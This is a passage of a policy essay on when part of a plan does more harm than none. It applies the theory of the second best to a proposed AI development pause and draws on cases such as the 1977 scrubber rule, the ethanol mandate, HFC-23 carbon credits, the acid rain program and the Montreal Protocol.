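That conclusion is nearly true by definition, because it measures closeness by the value achieved. It is still a useful corrective, because advocates often measure closeness by counting how many of their proposals have become law. Nobody wants a construction ban for its own sake, so it is not a basic good. A country that enacts half of a good plan's provisions may have moved toward the plan's purpose or away from it.

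### The fallacy of approximation

Philosophers including Avishai Margalit and David Estlund have warned against a "fallacy of approximation," the inference that because a whole package would be best, getting more of it must be better than getting less. In Estlund's view, when several things are desirable together and one is missing, the value of the rest is again an open question.

Wiens cites an example from the philosopher Robert Goodin. Someone's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. A new silver Ford matches two of the three features, but the buyer may well prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which matches none. Few people choosing a car would assume that the Ford must be better because it matches more of the ideal. Wiens values the mathematical theorem because it covers cases where small changes to an option's features change its value only slightly, so approximating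 the ideal seems safe.

It is a mistake to draw the inference without checking, though the conclusion may still be true. In another case that Wiens credits to Estlund, a doctor prescribes an ounce each of two medicines that strengthen each other. The patient asks whether taking half a dose of one would cause trouble. The doctor says it wouldn't, because more of either is always better, up to an ounce. The patient now knows that taking less than the full prescription is safe, but only because the doctor knew how these medicines work. With other drugs, half the prescription might be worse than none.

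### Two meanings of "second best"

In everyday speech the second best is the runner-up, or a compromise that falls short of what somebody wanted. Bertram (2023) uses the phrase this way in *The politics of the second-best* to describe a politics that doesn't hold out for purity when doing so would prevent improvements to many people's lives. His example is the British socialists who wanted to leave the European Union because its rules might obstruct a socialist government. He argues that leaving did not bring socialism and that it weakened protections British workers already had. Staying would have been second best, but better than leaving.

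In the technical sense, the second best is the best outcome available once one condition of the ideal has failed. Wiens notes that it could rank 47th among all imaginable outcomes. It may also look quite unlike the ideal. A reader commenting on Bertram's post suggests an example. In an ideal world employers would ignore race, but where racism persists, affirmative action may bring a society closer to equality than a rule that ignores race would.

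The two meanings can lead to opposite advice. In everyday use, accepting the second best usually means taking the partial measure on offer, but the technical second best may require rejecting it. Leicht used the everyday meaning when he headed part of his essay "Second Best Is Worst." He claims that the compromise version of a pause would be worse than no pause. In the technical sense, the heading would be a contradiction, because the second best is by definition the best of the remaining options.

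### When the parts need each other

That claim needs a simpler model than Lipsey and Lancaster's. The quantities in their model vary smoothly, but a legislature either passes a ban or doesn't. Leicht also expects one part of the package to be missing altogether, which is more like a ceiling on one quantity than a distorted balance between two. His argument depends on whether one part of the package needs another to be valuable.

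Suppose the plan has two parts: a halt to AI development in the United States and an international limit that binds other countries. The invented figures below show how much each combination would lower the risk of catastrophe, compared with no measure.

| | No international limit | International limit |
|---|---|---|
| **No domestic halt** | 0 | 1 |
| **Domestic halt** | −2 | 8 |

The domestic halt lowers the total by 2 if there is no international limit and raises it by 7 if there is one. Asking whether the halt is a good measure therefore has no single answer. In symbols, let a be 1 if the halt passes and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for the international limit. Then

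V = −2a + b + 9ab.

The last term is the extra value the parts have when combined, and here it is larger than everything else. Economists call such parts complements. The bottom left cell, where half of the plan is in place, is the worst of the four.

If the full plan is out of reach, the technical second best in this table is the international limit alone. If that is also out of reach, the next best is to do nothing. But the ideal is still useful even to someone who opposes the domestic halt. If the halt passes anyway, adding the international limit would raise the total from −2 to 8, a gain of 10. Without the halt, the limit adds only 1. A critic who accepted these figures and lost the argument over the halt would therefore have strong reason to support the international limit keenly.

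Leicht's reasoning fits this pattern closely. He writes that the pause proposal "hinges on its most complicated and least politically feasible element," the treaty, and that any version without it would probably backfire. The treaty's parts also depend on each other, because a single country that stayed out could attract the computing power and developers that everyone else had restricted. An agreement with nearly every country might therefore be worth far less than one with all of them.

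His argument requires two separate things to be true. The domestic halt must do harm on its own, and the parts must be likely to come apart. Suppose that the halt passes first, that the treaty follows with probability p, and that otherwise there would have been no treaty. The expected value of starting is

8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2,

which is positive if p is above 20 percent. With these figures, an advocate who thought the treaty had an even chance could reasonably support a measure that would be harmful by itself. Leicht, who expects politicians to stop at the domestic ban, thinks the chance is much smaller.

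Some advocates of a pause reject the −2. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to Leicht's essay, says that some of the people most worried about AI would welcome the slowdown from a data center moratorium "even if [it] lacks other pieces." The reply argues that a pause is meant to buy time. It also dismisses the question of which country leads the race, on the grounds that the race probably ends in extinction whoever is ahead. Someone with that view would be less concerned that development might move abroad, so long as there is less of it for a while.

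Suppose such a person puts the domestic halt alone at 2 and leaves the other figures as they are. The two parts are still complements, since together they are worth 8 and separately only 2 and 1. But the halt is now worth having even without the treaty, so a coalition that abandoned the treaty would still have done some good. Showing that a plan works far better as a whole is therefore not enough to show that half of it does harm. Leicht and his critics could agree that a treaty is vital and still disagree about the moratorium, because they differ on whether the figure in the bottom left cell is above or below zero. No theorem can supply that figure, because it depends on facts such as how much construction would move to other jurisdictions. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* expects that construction would move.

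## Laws that worked against their own purpose

Whether half a plan does harm depends on the facts of each case. Environmental law offers unusually good records because governments have counted tons of pollution for decades and economists have had time to debate the figures. In the United States, a rule on coal-fired power plants and a mandate for corn ethanol both grew out of coalitions whose members wanted different things. An international scheme that paid factories to destroy a waste gas went wrong without such a coalition.

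### Scrubbers and high-sulfur coal

When coal burns, the sulfur in it becomes sulfur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and causes acid rain. A power company can reduce these emissions by burning coal with less sulfur or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust. In the 1970s, much of the low-sulfur coal came from western states, while mines in Appalachia and the Midwest produced high-sulfur coal.

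Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. Coal that would emit 4 pounds could meet this limit if a scrubber removed 70 percent of the gas, while coal that would emit 1 pound needed no scrubber. Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana began to bring in low-sulfur western coal, and eastern mines stood to lose customers.

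Congress reopened the law in 1976 and 1977. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School described what followed in a 1980 article and a 1981 book, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. They describe a "clean air/dirty coal coalition." Environmental groups in the coalition wanted a scrubber on every new plant. They had spent years fighting cheaper methods, such as cutting emissions only when pollution peaked, because regulators would have trouble checking compliance. They also hoped scrubbers would protect the clean air of the West, where plants burned low-sulfur coal anyway. Eastern coal companies and the United Mine Workers wanted to stop utilities from switching to western coal. The environmentalists took up their allies' arguments. According to a summary of the 1980 article in the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, a Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern high-sulfur coal was "having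 a hard time getting a market."

Congress could have lowered the limit and let utilities decide how to meet it, or kept the limit and required scrubbers. Environmentalists would have liked both a lower limit and scrubbers, but utilities and eastern coal companies opposed that. Lowering the limit and letting utilities choose the method would have favored clean coal, so the coalition defeated that option.

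The key clause required new plants to cut emissions by a certain percentage from what their fuel would give off untreated. The EPA's final rule, in 1979, set the cut at up to 90 percent, or 70 percent for the cleanest coal. In practice every new plant needed a scrubber whatever coal it burned, so utilities had little reason to also pay for clean coal from far away. The coalition never asked Congress to vote openly on requiring scrubbers. It settled for vaguer wording in the law and filled the committee report with calls to protect eastern coal.

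Existing plants were exempt. Congress believed that controls were cheapest to add when a plant was expanding or changing its processes, according to *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal* in Issues in Science and Technology. The exemption also suited the owners of old plants, whose new competitors would face higher costs. It suited legislators too, according to Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, because they could place most of the burden on factories not yet built.

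A rough calculation shows how this exemption could undo the rule. A typical high-sulfur coal from the Midwest gives off 6.6 pounds per million Btu, according to Smith and Randle, in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981), a reply to Ackerman and Hassler. With a scrubber that removes 90 percent, a new plant burning this coal would emit 0.66 pounds, about half of what the 1971 limit allowed. An old plant burning it without a scrubber would emit all 6.6. Suppose that the cost of scrubbers leads utilities to keep a share f of their production at old plants when it would otherwise have moved to new ones. Pollution is then the same as under the 1971 limit if

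0.66 × (1 − f) + 6.6 × f = 1.2

which makes f about 9 percent. With a larger share than that, the stricter rule would increase pollution. Many old plants had to meet state limits, which makes the rule look better. If an old plant emitted only 4 pounds, the break-even share would be about 16 percent.

Ackerman and Hassler's article predicted that the rule would leave some of the country's most populous areas with a worse environment than if it had never taken effect. The conclusion of their book, which Brady (1982) quotes in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*, is milder. It says that the public would pay tens of billions of dollars for goals it could reach "more cheaply, more quickly, and more surely by other means," which would make the rule worse than the alternatives but not necessarily harmful.

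Smith, an EPA official, and Randle, a former colleague, objected that these criticisms applied to a draft. In 1978 the EPA had proposed that every new plant remove 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide. Forecasts for 1995 showed that this would produce 171,000 more tons of pollution in the Midwest than keeping the 1971 limit. But the rule that the EPA adopted was more flexible and allowed a cheaper kind of scrubber for low-sulfur coal. Forecasts for this version showed a cut of 186,000 tons in the Midwest and of 14 percent nationwide. The final rule would add about $8 billion to the industry's capital costs by 2000, compared with about $42 billion for the draft. Ackerman and Hassler preferred other alternatives, including a lower limit with a free choice of method. The forecast cost and emissions for that option were too close to those of the final rule for the model to distinguish the two.

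This is a strong reply to the charge of harm, but it rests on forecasts. If the new scrubbers had cost as much as the old kind, the model would have shown a slight increase in the Midwest. The forecasters also had to guess how long old plants would keep running. Legislators in 1977 had expected plants to close after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers in use that year were still running in 2018, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

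Bialek and colleagues examined how much the exemption contributed to this by comparing exempt boilers with boilers subject to the 1977 requirements, controlling for size, location and state regulation. Exempt boilers ran about 800 more hours a year. They were also 1.5 percentage points more likely to stay in operation another year, which is a large difference because few boilers close in any given year. Bialek and colleagues estimate that exempt boilers would have emitted about a third less under the 1977 requirements. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the study, again finds that the exemption delayed retirements.

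The working paper estimates that the extra pollution caused up to $65 billion in damage in 1998. Some of this may not have been a net national loss, because by then a national cap covered the largest plants, and if one of them emitted a ton less, another could emit a ton more. Owners also had a reason not to upgrade old plants, since a major modification could end the exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* reports some evidence that fear of enforcement reduced investment in these plants, although it did not find every effect it tested for.

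These later studies compare the scrubber rule with a rule that also covered old plants, so they don't prove that the scrubber rule backfired, though they are often cited as proof. They show that the 1977 law was worse than such a broader rule, if Congress could have passed one. To show harm, they would have to compare the law with the 1971 limit, and the best forecasts of the time predicted lower national emissions under the new rule than under that limit. Nobody has fully proved Ackerman and Hassler's claim about populous areas, but it is harder to dismiss, because a ton of sulfur dioxide does more damage where more people breathe it.

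### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal office that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their competitors have to close. The Baptists give the laws a respectable public purpose, and regulators are content because a simple ban is easy to administer. In the scrubber case, the environmentalists were the Baptists and the eastern coal companies were the bootleggers.

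The theory explains why a costly rule can attract support, but it does not show that the rule fails. Closing the bars on Sundays may well reduce drinking even if bootleggers profit from it. In that case the Baptists have got what they wanted and need not worry about the bootleggers' motives.

Advocates can learn more from how an ally would profit. A company that makes scrubbers has a selfish interest in a scrubber rule, but it profits only by selling equipment that removes sulfur, which is the rule's purpose. Eastern coal companies profit because the rule takes away the advantage of cleaner coal. That same feature makes the rule a poor way to reduce pollution, and if environmentalists had tried to fix it, they would have lost these allies.

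Yandle also thought such rules would be hard to reform. Each one comes from a hard political fight, and the winners will defend the result. He expected reform mainly when technology, prices or population shifted enough to change what supporters gained from a rule, or when voters learned that it harmed them more than it helped them. He cites AT&T's telephone monopoly, which weakened after microwave and satellite links made its wires less important.

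### The corn ethanol mandate

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel companies to blend renewable fuel, mostly corn ethanol, into gasoline. Congress passed it in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. It was meant to lower emissions and reduce the country's dependence on foreign fossil fuels, according to Illinois Newsroom's *Corn ethanol is fueling our cars and climate change, study says*. These aims gave people worried about the climate and people worried about imported oil a reason to support the same law. Corn growers wanted a bigger market, and Hill points out in *The sobering truth about corn ethanol* that farm groups have promoted ethanol as better for the environment than gasoline.

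The most damaging part of the law was a fixed quantity that pushed the use of corn ethanol up to 15 billion gallons a year, regardless of how much land that took. Congress did require that producing and burning a renewable fuel emit at least 20 percent less greenhouse gas than gasoline, but it exempted ethanol plants that were already operating or under construction when the law passed. In 2010 the EPA estimated that corn ethanol's emissions were 21.4 percent lower than gasoline's, so it barely met the requirement.

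That estimate depends on what happens to farmland. If ethanol plants buy more corn, its price rises, and farmers plant more of it. Some of them plow up grassland, which releases carbon stored in the soil. Farmers also use more fertilizer, part of which turns into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas.

Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, tried to measure each link in this chain. They first estimated statistically how much the mandate had raised crop prices. They then used land-use records to see how farmers had responded, in some cases field by field, and modeled soil and crops to estimate the effects on carbon and water. By their estimate, the mandate raised corn prices by 30 percent and other crop prices by 20 percent, and added 2.8 million hectares of corn between 2008 and 2016. Total cropland grew by 2.1 million hectares, which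 suggests that some of the new corn replaced other crops.

The same changes increased fertilizer use nationwide by 3 to 8 percent. Lark and colleagues concluded that corn ethanol's carbon intensity, or greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy, was no lower than gasoline's and probably at least 24 percent higher. Their figure leaves out emissions from land that farmers in other countries may have cleared to replace American crops.

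The ethanol industry responded on the day the study came out. The Renewable Fuels Association's *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022) argued that the study strung together worst-case assumptions and selected data, and noted that the National Wildlife Federation had funded the work. The U.S. Department of Agriculture, which also has a stake in corn, published a critical review that December. Neither the objections nor the study is wrong merely because of the interests behind it.

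USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) shows that the disagreement centers on how much carbon American soil has lost. Lark and colleagues put their own estimate of that loss into the EPA's 2010 analysis, which moved ethanol's emissions from 21.4 percent below gasoline's to at least 24.3 percent above them, a swing of almost 46 points. If the true swing were less than about half as large, ethanol would still have lower emissions than gasoline. Much depends on the land's earlier condition, because old grassland holds more carbon than a field left idle for a few years, and satellite records do not always distinguish the two well. The total also depends on the EPA's other figures, and it should be lower if ethanol plants now use less energy than the agency assumed in 2010.

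A much smaller error is enough to show that the mandate missed its own target. An increase of only 1.4 points would make ethanol fail the 20 percent requirement. So the evidence that corn ethanol fell short of what Congress promised is stronger than the evidence that it made the climate worse, although by Lark and colleagues' figures it did both.

Critics of the study can also argue that refiners would have bought a lot of ethanol without a mandate, because it raises the octane of gasoline and was sometimes cheap. In that case the mandate caused fewer extra gallons and less harm, but it was still harmful if each extra gallon is worse than gasoline. Someone whose goal was to import less oil could accept every number in the study and still count the law as a success.

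The law set yearly quantities only through 2022. Since then the EPA has been responsible for setting them, as the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *At bioenergy crossroads, should corn ethanol be left in the rear view?* explains. The government could now change course without a new act of Congress, but by then growers and ethanol producers had built their businesses around the mandate.

### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

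HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. It warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, and it is cheap to destroy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, a factory that destroyed it could earn credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies and governments in countries with emission limits bought the credits and could then emit that much more. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) covered projects in developing countries, and a similar scheme called Joint Implementation covered projects in countries such as Russia.

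The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) aimed to reduce emissions wherever that cost least, and HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production, seemed an ideal target. Factories could destroy it for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Nineteen projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of all that the CDM had issued. With such a large margin, factories could earn more from destroying the waste gas than from selling the refrigerant.

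Suppose a factory would normally release waste gas equivalent to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it destroys the gas and sells 100 credits, its emissions fall by 100 tonnes and the buyers' emissions rise by 100. The climate is unaffected, but the buyers save money. Now suppose the factory increases its waste to 150 tonnes, destroys all of it and sells 150 credits. Its emissions are still only 100 tonnes lower than they would have been without the scheme, but the buyers emit 150 tonnes more, so total emissions rise by 50 tonnes. Any credit for waste that a factory made on purpose therefore adds to total emissions, unless cheap credits persuaded governments to accept tighter limits.

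Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, looked for this in three Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, the projects dropped safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then increased the waste gases to unprecedented levels. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at least two plants did not make more of their main products, which they should have done if they had simply been busier.

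Kollmuss said researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the accusation. Schneider had a declared interest, as a member of the board that ran the CDM. But the timing is hard to explain otherwise, and he had found the same problem in the CDM itself. His earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, shows that factories in developing countries made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

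This does not prove that the whole program was harmful. According to Carbon Pulse's report on the CDM, research by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that some projects received too many credits and others too few. A factory that destroys more gas than it gets credit for leaves the climate better off. The two errors may have canceled out, so the CDM's HFC-23 projects as a group could have been roughly neutral for the climate even though some factories abused the rules.

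The flaw arose because the scheme paid for each tonne of waste destroyed at a price unrelated to the cost of destroying it, and set no firm limit on how much waste could count. No coalition had negotiated for this, and the factories had a reason to defend the arrangement only after it existed. Schneider's institute recommended international oversight of all such projects, and from 2013 the European Union's carbon market, the largest buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits. The owners of a few foreign chemical plants had much less influence in the European Union than corn growers have in Congress.

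### How the damage happens

The same few mechanisms turn up in many accounts of backfire, and each leaves different evidence.

- *Displacement* occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place or form that the rule does not reach. Farmers abroad who clear land because American corn goes into fuel tanks are an example, and Leicht's worry about AI development moving overseas is another. The evidence is activity that would not have been there without the rule, which means looking beyond the area the rule covers.
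- *Protection of old sources* occurs when strict rules for newcomers make existing facilities more valuable. The owners then run them harder and close them later. A ban on new data centers could likewise raise the value of those already built. Ages and operating hours reveal more here than the performance of the new facilities, which may be excellent.
- *Perverse incentives* make the damaging behavior pay. Yandle gives the example of catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust but need unleaded gasoline. Unleaded cost more, so some drivers filled up with leaded gasoline and ruined the converters. The best test is whether behavior changes when the payment or the price difference starts and stops, as it did with HFC-23.
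- *Defense by beneficiaries* makes a flaw last. It need not cause any damage itself, and it can grow up around a rule that nobody designed as a favor. Signs of it include lobbying against a repair that would leave the rule's stated purpose intact.

They can also reinforce one another. The scrubber rule raised the cost of new plants, which gave owners of old plants a larger advantage to protect.

### The acid rain program

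In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act again, creating an acid rain program that was also a bargain between groups with different aims, and it largely worked. The program capped power plants' total sulfur dioxide emissions and divided the total into one-ton allowances. According to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, a utility could burn cleaner coal, install a scrubber, run its dirtiest units less often or buy spare allowances from another utility.

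Environmentalists got a large, specified cut in pollution. President George H. W. Bush's administration got a showcase for using markets to control pollution, which the Environmental Defense Fund had promoted. Utilities could choose how to comply and got most of the allowances for free. Regions that mined high-sulfur coal did less well than in 1977, but Congress still made some concessions to them, including extra allowances for some plants that installed scrubbers.

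Emissions from power plants fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 10 million in 2005, even though the country was burning more coal. The program caused only part of that drop. Shipping by rail had become cheaper after Congress deregulated the railroads in 1980, and some utilities would have switched to western coal for that reason alone. But the cap on total emissions, unlike the scrubber rule, assured the public that emissions could not grow simply because old plants ran longer.

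The most important difference is that the 1990 law limited the pollution itself and let utilities choose how to reduce it. Low-sulfur coal regained its advantage, and utilities had no reason to install a scrubber if they could remove the same sulfur more cheaply another way. The cap eventually covered old plants as well as new ones. Under the 1977 rule, a utility could escape most of the cost of controlling sulfur by moving production from a new plant to an old one, but under the cap that move required more allowances.

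Congress also found a safer way to win the support of the owners of old plants, which was to give them free allowances. It based most of these on the fuel the plants had burned between 1985 and 1987, as Bialek and colleagues explain, so owners could not earn more by polluting more after the law passed, whereas the HFC-23 factories could. Owners also kept receiving allowances after a plant closed, so the allowances gave them no reason to keep it open. The exemption from the scrubber rule, by contrast, had value only while the old plant was running.

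Even with the program, new plants still needed scrubbers and old ones were still exempt. The cap became too loose as other rules and cheaper methods reduced emissions. Regulators tightened it in 2009 by making plants in many eastern states surrender two allowances for each ton they emitted, and separate limits followed in 2015. The price of an acid rain allowance, once as high as $860, fell at one point to a cent.

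## What an imperfect measure can gain for its cause

The cap on sulfur dioxide came 13 years after the scrubber rule, and it is hard to tell whether the flawed law helped bring about the better one or got in its way. Advocates who defend a flawed measure often hope that a better one will follow. They may admit that the measure does little good by itself, or even does some harm, but support it for what it could make possible later.

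Supporters who say an imperfect measure will help their cause can mean different things. The measure might be a first step that makes a stronger law easier to pass, a signal that changes which policies people consider reasonable, or a bargaining chip that supporters would give up in return for what they really want. A bill that never passes can still send a signal, but it can't be a first step, and nobody will concede much to get rid of it. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

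### A first step

*Sequencing* means adopting a weak measure first so that it builds support or capacity for a stronger one. Researchers have developed the idea most fully for climate policy. Economists usually recommend a price on carbon, such as a tax on each ton of emissions, because it lets companies find the cheapest ways to cut them. But a carbon price has obvious losers, and the people who would gain are mostly unorganized.

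Jonas Meckling of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues argued in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015) that governments can solve this problem by supporting clean energy first. Subsidies look less efficient than a carbon price, but they create companies and investors with a stake in further climate policy. The paper sums up the strategy as "Carrots buy sticks," according to E&E News. Nina Kelsey, a co-author, pointed to emissions trading plans that failed in Australia and the U.S. Congress, and Meckling thought a lack of strong local policies might have contributed to such failures. In CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?*, he says coalitions for cutting emissions grow stronger as green industries form and expand.

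Several of the same researchers later turned this into a method for choosing policies in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018), which uses Germany and California as examples. A government following the method identifies what is blocking the stronger policy and chooses an initial policy to remove that obstacle. One obstacle is the fear of free riding, as Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) explains. A country may hold back because it expects others to benefit from its efforts without making any of their own.

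This test is stricter than asking whether a measure is a step in the right direction, because advocates have to name the obstacle and explain how the measure would remove it. They may also need to tie the two policies together. For example, *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, recommends linking the closure of German coal plants to a higher carbon price in the following decade, so that the closures have a lasting effect on total emissions. Otherwise, under an emissions cap, other plants could use the allowances that the closed ones no longer needed.

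Whether an imperfect first step helps its cause depends largely on who benefits from it. Solar panel makers would gain from a carbon price because it would make coal power more expensive. Corn growers gained from the ethanol mandate, but a stricter rule that judged each fuel by its emissions could cost them their market. The mandate created a lobby that supports it but has little reason to want a better climate law.

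### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known example of a weak agreement that became a strong one. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original treaty required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out, joined over the next two years. In 1992 the parties brought forward the deadline for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996.

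The treaty's design made it easier to strengthen. It required regular scientific reviews from 1990 onward. The parties could vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, and the result bound all of them without a new round of ratification. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country gained less by staying out.

The weak first version was only partly responsible for the later success. Evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica grew much stronger soon after the signing, and chemical companies were working on substitutes. Governments might have agreed on a strict treaty around 1990 even if they had signed nothing in 1987. But they would have had to settle membership, reporting and trade rules at the same time, so the early agreement probably saved years.

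The Montreal treaty required only modest cuts at first, but it included most of the major producers from the start. The federal data center moratorium would do the reverse, imposing a drastic limit on one country and leaving the agreement among countries for later, which makes Montreal a weaker precedent for it. A closer parallel would be an AI treaty that at first required very little, perhaps only that governments report large training runs, and that had a procedure for adding stricter limits.

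Still, domestic restrictions did play a part in the history of CFCs. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. In 1986 the American industry's main lobbying group endorsed international limits, partly because its members feared stricter rules at home that foreign competitors would escape. American AI companies that could not build at home might likewise ask for limits on their rivals abroad. Or they might lobby to repeal the moratorium, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty.

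### When the weak measure replaces the strong one

*Crowding out* occurs when a weak measure lowers support for a stronger one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein looked for this in six experiments published in 2019.

In the first study, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers, and all of them read about two climate policies. One was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The other was a *nudge*, a policy that steers people toward a choice without forcing them or costing them much. It would supply households with renewable electricity unless they asked for something else. Half of the participants could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Seventy percent of the first group adopted the tax, but only 55 percent of the second group did, even though they could have adopted both policies.

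The later experiments varied the design. Some participants read a description of the tax that stressed how much it would add to the cost of necessities. For others, the weak measure was enrolling workers in a retirement savings plan by default, and the strong one was raising the Social Security tax to expand the program. Three of the experiments compared people who decided on the strong measure first with people who decided on the weak one first.

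| Participants | Strong measure | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 recruited online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 recruited online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| | Carbon tax, costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 802 recruited online | Carbon tax, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| | The same, with the retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 recruited online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
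| | Social Security expansion | 59% | 41% |
| 641 policy school graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| | Social Security expansion | 64% | 54% |
| 757 in the last experiment | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

Support fell in nine of these ten comparisons. Four of the nine drops were not statistically significant on their own, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Across the combined environmental results, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. Expertise gave little protection, since crowding out was also significant among the policy school graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

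The exception in the table is the retirement nudge, which did not reduce support for a carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first also did not reduce support for the nudge. The researchers concluded that a nudge gives people false hope of solving the problem without paying much. Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although a carbon tax would reduce emissions far more.

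In the last experiment, the researchers removed the effect. Support for the carbon tax was 60 percent among people who considered the nudge first, and 72 percent among those who also read that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions. Another group read that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, and 73 percent of them supported the tax. Neither explanation significantly changed support for the nudge.

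These were hypothetical choices that people made in a few minutes. Sequencing works through industries and institutions over many years, so the findings don't refute it. A subsidy for wind power could lower support for a carbon tax this year and, within a decade, create an industry that campaigns for one.

Crowding out also does not always make a weak measure harmful. Suppose a tax would cut emissions 20 times as much as a nudge. Passing the nudge would then do harm, on average, only if it reduced the tax's chance of becoming law by more than 5 percentage points. If the tax had only a 3 percent chance, the nudge would be worth having even if it eliminated that chance. A 15-point drop in a survey does not mean a 15-point drop in the chance that a law will pass, and nobody has measured how the two are related.

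A data center moratorium resembles the nudge in that most voters would not expect to pay for it themselves, and it might satisfy some who would otherwise have demanded regulation of AI models. The last experiment suggests that telling people plainly how little the measure would do about dangerous models could help. But the researchers gave people such information just before they decided and, unlike a campaigner trying to pass a moratorium, had no reason to oversell the nudge.

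A moratorium is easiest to defend as a first step toward a treaty if it removes a known obstacle to the treaty, if the people who benefit from it would also benefit from the treaty, and if its supporters still think afterwards that the main problem is unsolved. A pause that residents sought because of noise or electricity bills does not obviously meet any of these conditions, so safety advocates would have to connect it to the treaty themselves.

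### A signal

The *Overton window*, named after Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan, is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming too extreme to the public. People who want a policy outside the window often try to move it by making a bold demand, hoping that milder proposals will then sound reasonable. But the concept only describes what is acceptable and does not imply that a bold demand will widen the range. The demand might instead discredit milder ideas that resemble it.

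Backing a moratorium in New Mexico went from hopeless in July to part of the winning candidate's platform for governor in September. But according to KRWG, the backlash was strongest in the south of the state, around the Oracle and OpenAI campus, so a large and unpopular construction project may have done more to change opinion than the sponsors' proposal did. The pause became acceptable as a way to protect water supplies and household budgets, so its acceptance is weak evidence about whether voters have become more willing to limit AI itself.

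The *radical flank effect* is the effect of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do. Historical cases are hard to interpret. For example, radicals may turn to extreme tactics because the moderates are already gaining support, which makes it look as though the radicals helped them.

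*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about two activist groups and rated each. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate. The first group varied in both its goals and its tactics, which earlier studies had not separated. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

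The radical tactics helped the moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support for it rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points, and people also became somewhat more willing to sign its petitions or attend its events. The gain in support was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. Participants who had just read about vandalism saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

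Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, demanding an end to all use of animals reduced that support about twice as much as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood did.

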